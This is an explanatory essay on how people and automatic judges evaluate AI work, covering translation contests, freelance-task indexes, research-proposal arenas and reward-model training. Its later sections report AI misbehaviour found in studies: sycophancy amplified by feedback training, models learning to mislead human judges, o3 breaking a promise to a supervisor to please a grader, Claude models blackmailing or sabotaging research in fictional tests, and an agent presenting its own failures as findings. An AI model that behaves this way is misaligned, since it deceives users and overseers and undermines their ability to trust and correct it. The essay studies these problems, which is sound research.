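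The raters marked errors, then scored each passage from 0 to 100, and still found large differences. In Icelandic, for example, the human translation scored 87.5, the best machine translation 77.6 and the tenth-best entry about 46. Speech researchers got a similar benefit by testing the best voices separately from the rest, which changed the systems being compared instead of the material.

Fiction was the exception because too few stories were available to select by difficulty, so the English fiction came from a single amateur story. In 11 of the 12 languages for which the organisers give scores by kind of text, the top-ranked translation from English did better on this story than on any other kind of text, and in several it scored above 98. Such high scores could mean that the task was too easy or, as Kocmi and colleagues suggest, that raters looking for errors give high marks to a translation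 that has none but has lost the author's voice.

A second look at the Serbian translations supports this. A translation researcher re-marked 40 documents in nine versions, noting both errors and exceptionally natural, idiomatic passages. GemTrans, which had finished eighth or ninth in the official ranking, had the most such passages, covering 5.7% of its words. The human translation had about 4.2% and the official winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 3.5%. GemTrans also made many errors, so its low rank may be fair. But a method that only subtracts points for errors can't reward a translation for being better than correct, and using harder texts won't remove that limit.

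This was one person's opinion of 40 documents. The same researcher found that the official Serbian raters had left nonexistent words unmarked and marked correct passages as wrong, so some of the contest's rankings may be less reliable than their significance tests suggest.

### Human translations as a yardstick

In 2025, the human translation reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs that people evaluated. In Chinese, ten systems ranked above the human translation.

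This is strong evidence that good systems now match or beat the translations WMT buys from agencies, but not that they beat the best human translators. Kocmi and colleagues point out that WMT's translations don't get the editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation would, and different agencies supplied different languages. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini beat the human translation by 9.8 points to 9.6. Both scores are close to zero, so matching the human version there means very little.

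The organisers announced further changes to the method for 2026: raters would judge translations side by side, weaker systems would get fewer ratings as the evaluation went on, and failing to follow instructions would count as an error (WMT, 2026). Side-by-side judging should help raters notice more, as it did for the language students who judged literary translations.

The contest also largely stopped using human translations as a benchmark. According to WMT, any reference translations would be machine output that people had edited or software had selected, so the contest can no longer show directly whether a machine matches someone who translates from scratch.

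### Can automatic scoring see more?

Software might be a cheaper alternative to human raters who miss small differences. Popov and colleagues tested two automatic error detectors on their Russian passages. The detectors found 33% and 44% of the errors that professional translators had marked, while the native speakers found 52% and WMT's hurried raters only 21%. The comparison doesn't count false alarms, and a detector that marks more text will cover more of the true errors, so the software did not necessarily judge better than WMT's raters.

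Automatic scores do worse at ranking systems that are already good. In 2025 they placed one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it between eighth and twelfth for Japanese and fifth or sixth for Estonian. Its developers had trained it using similar automatic scores, which may explain much of the gap.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared three automatic scores with the human ratings from 2025. Among the translations that human raters had liked best, the correlations were 0.50, 0.17 and 0.07. They are weak partly because these translations averaged 94 out of 100, and a narrow range lowers any correlation, as it did for accepted papers at NeurIPS. The human ratings are also noisy. But when the scores were used to pick the better of two translations of the same text, they agreed with the human raters only 56% to 58% of the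 time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The three scores agreed closely on a much larger pool of new translations, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.87. Kanojia and colleagues attribute this agreement to the easy part of the job, telling usable translations from broken ones.

Even there, the scores missed a serious error. The researchers had seven AI models translate 3,277 documents for the 2026 contest and used two of the scores to pick the best translation of each. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Any reader of Kazakh would have immediately rejected a translation in Russian.

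A language check fixed this fault. Human raters in the 2026 contest then scored the resulting selection up to 17 points below the strongest systems in some languages. People could still see large differences between translations that the automatic scores had ranked as the best.

### Showing that two systems are equal

Suppose 50 people compare two chatbots and vote 27 to 23. The difference isn't significant, but the panel is too small to show that the chatbots are equally good. The first chatbot's true share of the vote could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%, which would put it anywhere from 69 Elo points behind to 129 ahead. Even if voters really preferred one chatbot 60–40, a panel of 50 would fail to find a significant difference more than two thirds of the time.

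Evidence of equality requires a different test. The organiser first decides on the largest difference that would be too small to matter, Δ. The systems count as equivalent only if the votes rule out a difference larger than Δ in both directions. Statisticians call this the "two one-sided tests" procedure. In practice, it means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. If two systems are exactly equal, the number of decisive votes needed for a 90% chance of showing it is about

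n ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² / (4Δ²) ≈ 2.71/Δ²

Showing that two chatbots are within 10 Elo points of each other takes about 13,000 votes, roughly as many as detecting a 10-point gap.

An equivalence test only addresses a shortage of votes. With enough voters, it would find any two systems equivalent if everyone voted by tossing a coin or if every question were too easy. Even a panel that sees the differences well can produce equal win rates if each system does better on half of the questions.

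In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) applied an equivalence test to leading AI models. Forty-seven volunteers rated ten models' answers to 62 questions on a five-point scale of how faithfully each answer matched one written by experts. The researchers converted the ratings into a "deviation" from 0% (a perfect match) to 100% (the worst possible). Claude and Gemini had deviations of 47% and 49%, while the other eight models, including ChatGPT, fell between 78% and 81%. The researchers report that all 28 pairs among those eight were equivalent to within 5 percentage points, and 24 of them to within 3.

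The eight equivalent models were the lowest scorers, with average ratings between 1.8 and 1.9 out of 5. This is close to the bottom of the scale, where there is little room for differences to show. The ratings measured resemblance to a single reference answer, as Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge, so a correct answer that took a different approach could score badly. The volunteers had collected the answers from the models' own websites before rating them with the names hidden, so they may have recognised some.

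The paper's equivalence results also don't follow from the test it describes. That test ignores the fact that all the models answered the same questions, and with the reported margins of error, it could not show equivalence to within 3 points even for two models with identical averages. For Llama and DeepSeek, the pair furthest apart, the 90% interval would run from about −0.8 to 6.6 points, which also fails the 5-point limit. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, because the eight did well and badly on much the same questions, and it might well support the 5-point result.

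A convincing claim of equality would also need evidence that the judges could have detected a difference. An organiser can get this evidence by including pairs with a known difference, such as an answer and a copy with one fact changed, and counting how often the panel picks the right one. The volunteers in this study separated Claude and Gemini from the rest by about 30 points, so they could detect a very large difference, but the study didn't check whether they could detect a difference of 5 points.

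## What do professional graders find when AI does a whole job?

Finished commissioned work, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement, gives graders more to check than a chatbot's answer. They can open the files, read what the client asked for and look at what a professional delivered. Graders who do this find large differences between AI models that look almost equal in other evaluations. Experts are less reliable when they judge a research plan that nobody has carried out yet.

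### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are models that can operate software and handle files by themselves, on 240 freelance projects. Most of the projects were bought from the people who had done the work. They cover 23 categories, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and materials and must produce the finished work.

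Three graders compare each AI result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists first, but a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards.

The professional's version serves as the reference, so the evaluation isn't blind, and graders may mark the AI version down because AI made it. But many of the early failures were basic defects rather than matters of taste. Among the AI deliverables the researchers analysed, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

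At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Two rivals passed five each, so Manus led by a single project. Graders also compared pairs of AI deliverables and chose the one closer to being acceptable, to separate agents that nearly always failed. On the resulting Elo scale, which sets the human professionals at 1,000, Manus scored 509 and the lowest agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 411. Under the rating formula, Manus would win about 64% of comparisons with Gemini, although a client would have rejected nearly all the work from both.

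### How much the graders agree

The graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an AI deliverable passed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because almost everything failed.

The published figures allow a rough correction for chance. If the 94.4% refers to pairs of graders, two graders disagreed on 5.6% of deliverables. The majority passed about 1.75% on average across the six agents. For both figures to hold, a single grader must have passed between 3.4% and 4.6% of the work. The lower figure applies if every success was a 2–1 decision, and the higher one if every success was unanimous. At 4.6%, chance agreement is 0.046² + 0.954², or 0.912, so

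κ = (0.944 − 0.912) / (1 − 0.912) ≈ 0.36

At 3.4%, kappa is only about 0.15. This estimate ignores the researchers' audit of work that graders had marked as successful, but it shows why the test needs three graders. A single grader would have passed at least about twice as many projects as the majority did.

When two graders compared a pair of AI deliverables and could call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time. They picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so in most disagreements one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner.

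Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex. Some of that fall will be arithmetic and will happen even if the graders are no worse at their job. If AI passes 41% of projects and kappa stays between 0.15 and 0.36, raw agreement will drop to between 59% and 69%.

### From six projects to 99

The automation rate has risen quickly. Except for the newest model's, the rates below come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. The newest model's rate comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Each project count is the rate multiplied by 240, the total number of projects.

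| AI agent | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure is based on 240 projects, so its margin of error is about six points either way, far too small to account for the rise. Anthropic also reports rates of about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

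The professionals' work has stayed the same throughout, so the rate, unlike an Arena rating, doesn't depend on which rivals are in the test. It could still shift if the graders' standards change. Regrading some of the 2025 deliverables alongside new ones would show whether those standards have changed.

Some of the improvement comes from better equipment. For the update that included Claude Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The results measure the whole setup, which is probably what a customer cares about, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

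Claude Opus 4.6 passed 10 of the freelance projects and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 99, although they were only one point apart on Arena's text leaderboard in November. A company that chose between them by their Arena ratings would have missed this difference in their ability to finish a job.

### Faults that only show when someone opens the file

One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model of the room. The 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail, so a grader who looked only at the picture might have accepted flawed work. In another project, Claude Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but a closer look showed that the prongs around the stone were crudely rounded.

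The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to see whether it could replace the human graders. The judge opened both deliverables in the relevant software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its strictness so that it passed about as much of four earlier models' work as people had, 3.3%. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
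|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order (a correlation of 0.90), but its pass mark, set on older work, was unreliable for new work that looked better than it was. The researchers think the judge and the agents it grades fail for the same reason, because both are weak at operating professional software. If they are right, an AI judge will be most misleading about models that have learned to make work look finished.

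### The same professions, a much higher score

In 2025, professional graders working blind on OpenAI's GDPval found that the best AI models produced work close in quality to that of human experts. At about the same time, graders for the Remote Labor Index rejected more than 97% of each model's work. The results differed widely even though both tests used realistic assignments and human judges.

The two studies tested AI on different kinds of work. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own jobs. Mazeika and colleagues describe these as specific kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. The projects Mazeika and colleagues used include far more design, audio and video, and took professionals more than twice as long on average as the work in earlier tests.

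GDPval results often appear as a win-or-tie rate, the share of tasks on which graders preferred the AI's work to the professional's or saw no difference. If an AI model wins 35 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 45, its rate is 55%, even though the professional won more often. A rate of 50% means parity only if there are no ties.

Newer figures for GDPval tasks may not come from professionals. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much useful work AI does for the energy it consumes, uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare the AI's work with the expert deliverables from GDPval. It counts a task's full value if the AI wins or ties and nothing if it loses, so a small bias in the judge can change the total considerably. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed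 with each other. That gap is fairly small, but the freelance projects showed that an automated judge can perform well on old models and then badly overrate new ones, so scores from professionals and scores from software shouldn't go on the same chart.

### Level on benchmarks, 17 points apart at work

The research group Epoch AI grades AI models on tasks from its own staff's work. In its October 2026 test, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing a graphic, writing a short research report and planning a study. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have. It had one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

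In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. They warn against concluding that the models are nearly two thirds of the way to automating the work, because the criteria they meet may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The report might satisfy many items on a checklist even though its conclusion was wrong.

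*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a 17-point gap between the two leading models in a new round in November, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which stayed at 65%. The two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, where *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had just reported a record score for Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the main findings.

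This is good evidence that careful experts can still see differences where benchmark scores show none. But a test this small can't measure the gap precisely. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, October's eleven tasks would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 34 points. The criteria also come from a single employer, and another research group might care less about a clean chart and more about something Fable 5.2 does badly.

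Epoch's choice of tasks also partly explains why no model met the standard on any of them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If the test keeps dropping whatever AI can do, models will keep failing everything that remains, however much they improve. The freelance index avoids this problem by keeping its solved projects.

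### Proposals that nobody has tried

A research proposal is harder to grade than a floor plan because the work it describes hasn't been done yet. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 105 computer science researchers to compare proposals by 24 AI systems. Fourteen were ordinary models and ten were research agents, which take a model through steps such as criticising and revising its own ideas. For each topic, every system was given the titles and abstracts of the papers that a published paper had cited, and had to propose a new method.

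The researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on topics in their own fields without knowing which system had written each idea. To judge overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather spend their own time and resources on.

Two experts gave the same verdict on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Ties made up 10.6% of the verdicts and the rest were split almost evenly between the two positions, so experts would agree about 41% of the time by chance. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.27, which means a single expert's verdict on a proposal is quite noisy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with that level of agreement. Even if a tie counts as halfway between the two wins, alpha could be at most about 0.4, unless ties were much more common in the comparisons that several experts judged.

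The ranking of the systems was nevertheless very stable. When the researchers repeatedly removed half the experts at random, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.980 with the original ranking. Leaving out one field of research at a time gave 0.998. Each system had taken part in more than 400 comparisons, enough for much of the noise to cancel out.

These checks were also fairly easy to pass. Each reduced panel contained half of the original experts, so its ranking was bound to resemble the full panel's. The systems also differed widely in quality. GPT-5.1, in first place, was 619 points ahead of the last system, which implies it would win 97% of their comparisons. The top few systems were much closer together, and their margins of error overlapped.

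Adjusting for the length of the proposals changed the ranking far more than removing half the experts did. After the adjustment, the correlation with the original ranking for overall quality fell to 0.84. Length may partly reflect substance, since the weakest systems often wrote something closer to an abstract than a full plan. But removing half the experts wouldn't reveal whether they all overvalue detail.

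The published papers offered a possible outside check. Systems whose proposals were closer to what the human researchers had done ranked no higher than the others. This is weak evidence either way, because the similarity measure barely distinguished between proposals on the same topic, and a good idea may differ from the published one.

### When researchers carried the ideas out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si et al., 2025) tested whether experts can recognise promising ideas by having the ideas carried out. Each of 43 recruited researchers carried out a randomly assigned idea, written by either a human expert or an AI system. Reviewers then scored the finished research, and the study compared these scores with the ones the same ideas had received as proposals.

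| Criterion | Change in AI ideas' score | Change in human ideas' score |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI ideas led on effectiveness by 6.00 to 4.83 as proposals, but trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 after the experiments. The final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the safest conclusion is only that the AI ideas lost their lead.

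Reviewers of a completed project can see whether the method worked instead of having to guess from a proposal, and they apply a stricter standard once there are experiments to criticise. Stricter reviewing alone should have lowered the scores for AI and human ideas by similar amounts, but most of the scores for human ideas barely changed. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that weaker researchers got the AI ideas. The first reviewers seem to have seen promise in the AI ideas that the experiments didn't bear out.

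For this reason, the stability of the *Ideation Arena* ranking is weak evidence that its top systems would produce the best research. Stability shows that another group of similar experts would probably prefer the same proposals. The ranking may still predict research results, since the two studies used different systems and the earlier one compared AI with people rather than one AI system with another. Carrying out a randomly chosen set of the *Ideation Arena* proposals would show whether it does.

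Some research can be judged by its results alone, without anyone assessing how promising the ideas sound. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. But the test covers only one technique, and this approach works only when a number can measure success, just as automatic proof checking works only for mathematics written in a form a computer can read.

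### What careful grading costs

Expert grading has a reputation for being too slow and expensive to keep up with AI, but this is only partly true. Grading one agent on the Remote Labor Index took three people an average of 11.4 minutes each on 240 projects:

240 × 3 × 11.4 minutes ≈ 137 hours

Ten graders could finish the grading in two working days. Even at $100 an hour, they would cost about $13,700. Claude Fable 5 alone had a budget of up to $150 a project, or $36,000 for the full set, so running an agent can cost more than grading its work.

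Comparing two similar systems requires much more grading time. Each GDPval comparison takes a professional more than an hour. By the formula for the number of votes needed to detect a small difference, a 55–45 preference requires about 1,050 decisive verdicts. One full-time grader would need at least six months, and by then both models would probably be out of date. Epoch's newsletter announced the tie between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on 23 October 2026, and 17 days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Epoch could publish new results that same month because its test is so small, which also makes the 17-point gap uncertain.

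An AI judge could reduce the graders' work by screening projects first. The judge that the Center for AI Safety tested passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, or 43 projects. If people graded only those, they would need about 25 hours instead of 137, and could still reject any that only looked finished. This would be safe only if the AI judge rarely rejected work that people would accept. To check that, people would also have to grade a random sample of its rejections.

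Replacing the experts with AI judges is riskier. On research proposals, the best AI judge matched an expert's preference 72.6% of the time, counting ties as half a match. That appears to be more often than one expert matches another, though Chen, Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that AI judges are still unreliable. An AI judge may have learned what experts usually like, which helps it predict their votes but not correct their mistakes. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

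Human grading will probably get slower as AI work improves. A grader can reject a corrupted file in seconds, but has to check every room of a good floor plan before accepting it. The average grading time of 11.4 minutes comes from a period when almost all the work failed. Mazeika and colleagues suggest using more experienced graders and giving them longer, which would make each verdict more expensive.

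## What happens when models are trained on these verdicts?

A model in training produces far more outputs than people can grade. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human verdicts, fit a reward model to them and use it to grade the rest. Any error the reward model picks up from the judges then affects everything it grades.

### From comparisons to a training signal

A reward model takes a request x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). Developers usually fit it to comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry form that also turns votes into leaderboard ratings:

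P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Software adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of raters prefer the first of two answers, the ideal gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers can use the rewards in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the software changes the model itself so that high-reward answers become more common, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this second method:

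new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(x, y))

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers on which raters split 60–40. With β = 1, it ends up giving the preferred answer 60% of the time. With β = 5, the odds become 1.5^5, or 7.6 to 1, and it gives that answer 88% of the time. Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model.

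### What the reward model inherits from the panel

Rater drift mainly affects absolute labels such as "acceptable", and Chen and colleagues warn that labels from different periods reflect different standards. Suppose a firm labels short answers from one model in January and longer answers from its successor in December, when its raters have become stricter. A reward model trained on all the labels together will score long answers too low.

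Comparisons have a different weakness, because a vote records which answer won but not by how much. If 90% of raters prefer an answer, the ideal reward gap is 2.20, but if 55% do, it is only 0.20. A developer who collects one vote per pair, or keeps only the majority's choice, records both preferences the same way. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models gave about the same gap to pairs that divided raters as to pairs they agreed on, even when the training data included every rater's label. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) reports that reward models also do worse on pairs that divide raters, though a change to the training method helps. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries to teach reward models how strong a preference is, for instance by treating agreement among raters as a sign of strength.

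Some recorded preferences may not be real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the inconsistent ratings of chatbot greetings, argue that labels are sound when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use a rating form that doesn't distort those views. Choosing between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meets these conditions. Rating "helpfulness" may not, because one rater may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Asking each rater twice wouldn't reveal this difference, because both could answer consistently.

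When the researchers removed the less consistent raters from a dataset on harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The labels that a model learns from for those requests would therefore depend on which raters the developer kept.

### Keeping the best of 16

Suppose a judge's score for each output is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If a model writes 16 outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that under these assumptions the gain in score divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances.

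If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41. The winner's score is then 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above average. Quality accounts for half the variance, so 1.25 of that lead comes from higher quality and 1.25 from error.

Now suppose the outputs become more alike, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 while the judge's error stays the same. The winner's score is 1.97 above average, but quality accounts for only a fifth of the variance:

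| Spread of quality | Spread of error | Gain in quality | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

When outputs differ less in quality, selecting the ones judges prefer rewards the judges' errors more. Developers whose models do nearly everything well will have this problem unless they move to harder tasks, where quality varies more.

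Averaging nine judges whose errors are independent, as in the last row, cuts the spread of the error to a third and almost doubles the gain in quality. If the judges shared their errors, the second row would still apply.

### When more selection lowers quality

Under those assumptions, selection always improves quality on average, but by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues found that real optimisation can do worse. Human labels were too expensive for their experiment, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then fitted smaller reward models to those labels and optimised against them. As they optimised harder, scores from the large model rose and then fell, while scores from the smaller models kept rising.

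For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed the formula

score = d(a − b·d), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model normally writes, and a and b depend on the small reward model. The score peaks when d reaches a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at a/b. Increasing the number of answers from 16 to 1,000 only raises d from 1.35 to 2.43. Bigger reward models and more labels gave better results, while reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

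Large errors on a few bad outputs can cause such a fall, though independent normal errors can't. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a small example in which a flawed score overrates some rare, poor outputs. As the number of candidates grows, selection first raises true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68. Quality then falls towards 0.10 because the candidates nearly always include an overrated output, which is selected. If the score overrates a common output, selection lowers quality from the start.

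In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the large model's verdicts were correct by definition, so the decline came entirely from the small models' failure to copy them. Human judges make errors, and a reward model that copied their verdicts perfectly would copy those errors too.

### Raters who like to hear that they are right

Shapira and colleagues studied one such error, a preference for answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. They proved that, in an idealised form of training, mild optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing answers tend to earn higher rewards than answers that correct the user.

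They then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they compared 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-reward answer from larger and larger samples made the model agree with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest, where the reward model favoured the corrections.

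The effect also depends on how strongly the model favors the correct answer. If its answers almost never agree with the mistake, training has almost no such answers to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst when the person who asks the question also judges the answers, because someone with a misconception tends to prefer an answer that repeats it. They didn't test this, but it is worth testing because Arena votes and chatbot thumbs-up ratings both come from the person who asked.

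OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It didn't measure how much the ratings alone contributed.

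Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on users' approval, which the new reward had also trained the model to win. The experts judged by a different standard, although they worried mainly about the model's tone and none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when trial results look good.

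### Do judges make more mistakes after training?

The users in OpenAI's trial said what they liked, so their verdicts could not be checked against a right answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with right answers. In that study, 35 people judged answers to questions about long passages, and ten engineering and computer science students judged short programs. The judges saw outputs that small models produced before and after training on human feedback or an imitation of it, without knowing which were which.

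| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model based on Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple automatic tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained on their verdicts, the judges approved more outputs, even though hardly any more were correct. The judges spent at least as long on each output as before, so a drop in effort doesn't seem to explain the change. Each question about a passage had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random.

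However, the judges had only three minutes for each question, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read the average passage. The study doesn't show how judges with enough time would have done.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports a more serious problem in the training. The reward models didn't have access to the passages, so they couldn't identify which answers were correct. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore do little to make its answers more accurate, but it could still make them more convincing.

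Chandna and colleagues repaired the experiment based on Arena votes, one of the three, and switched to a newer model. Training then raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether people would also make more mistakes when judging answers from the model trained in the repaired experiment.

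Wen and colleagues' figures are still evidence about people, because the judges did accept more wrong outputs, but they tell us little about what normal training does to a model. The mistake in the set-up resembles a situation that human raters will face more often as AI work gets harder to check, where they lack the information to verify an answer and can only reward how convincing it sounds.

### Models that side with the grader

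A model can earn high rewards by doing what its developers want or by doing whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The model's behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what models believe about the grader.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught one copy of each version that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and taught another copy that the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. The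 table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was mostly honest when it believed that honesty scored well, so a test that rewarded honesty would have made it look trustworthy. Later versions also followed the grader more on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leaders, which suggests that training increased the grader's influence in particular.

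The evidence comes from one training run, and the trend was weaker on some of the coding tests. The grader was software, and nobody has shown the same growth with a human panel. If it happens with people too, a panel's approval would show how a model behaves when it expects that panel to judge it, but not how it behaves otherwise.

### Training that carries over

Developers may still do better with human feedback than without it. In Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment, a reward model based on ordinary people's preferences between chatbot answers raised accuracy on reading questions by 23 points. Gao and colleagues' scores rose before they fell, so a moderate amount of optimisation helped. They also list summarising, answering questions and general assistance among the uses of reward models, and software can't easily score these tasks in any other way.

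Behavior learned from human feedback doesn't always carry over to new situations. Anthropic used mostly ordinary conversations to train its Claude 4 models to behave well. In fictional tests where the models worked as agents with software tools, they sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this without simply having the models practice the tests.

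Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of good behaviour in situations much like the tests. An AI judge had picked these examples, and training on them only reduced the rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%. The result was worse when the researchers picked examples by their scores from the preference model, Anthropic's reward model for human feedback training. They think these scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in such situations.

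Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with about 1/28 of the text, and the model did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

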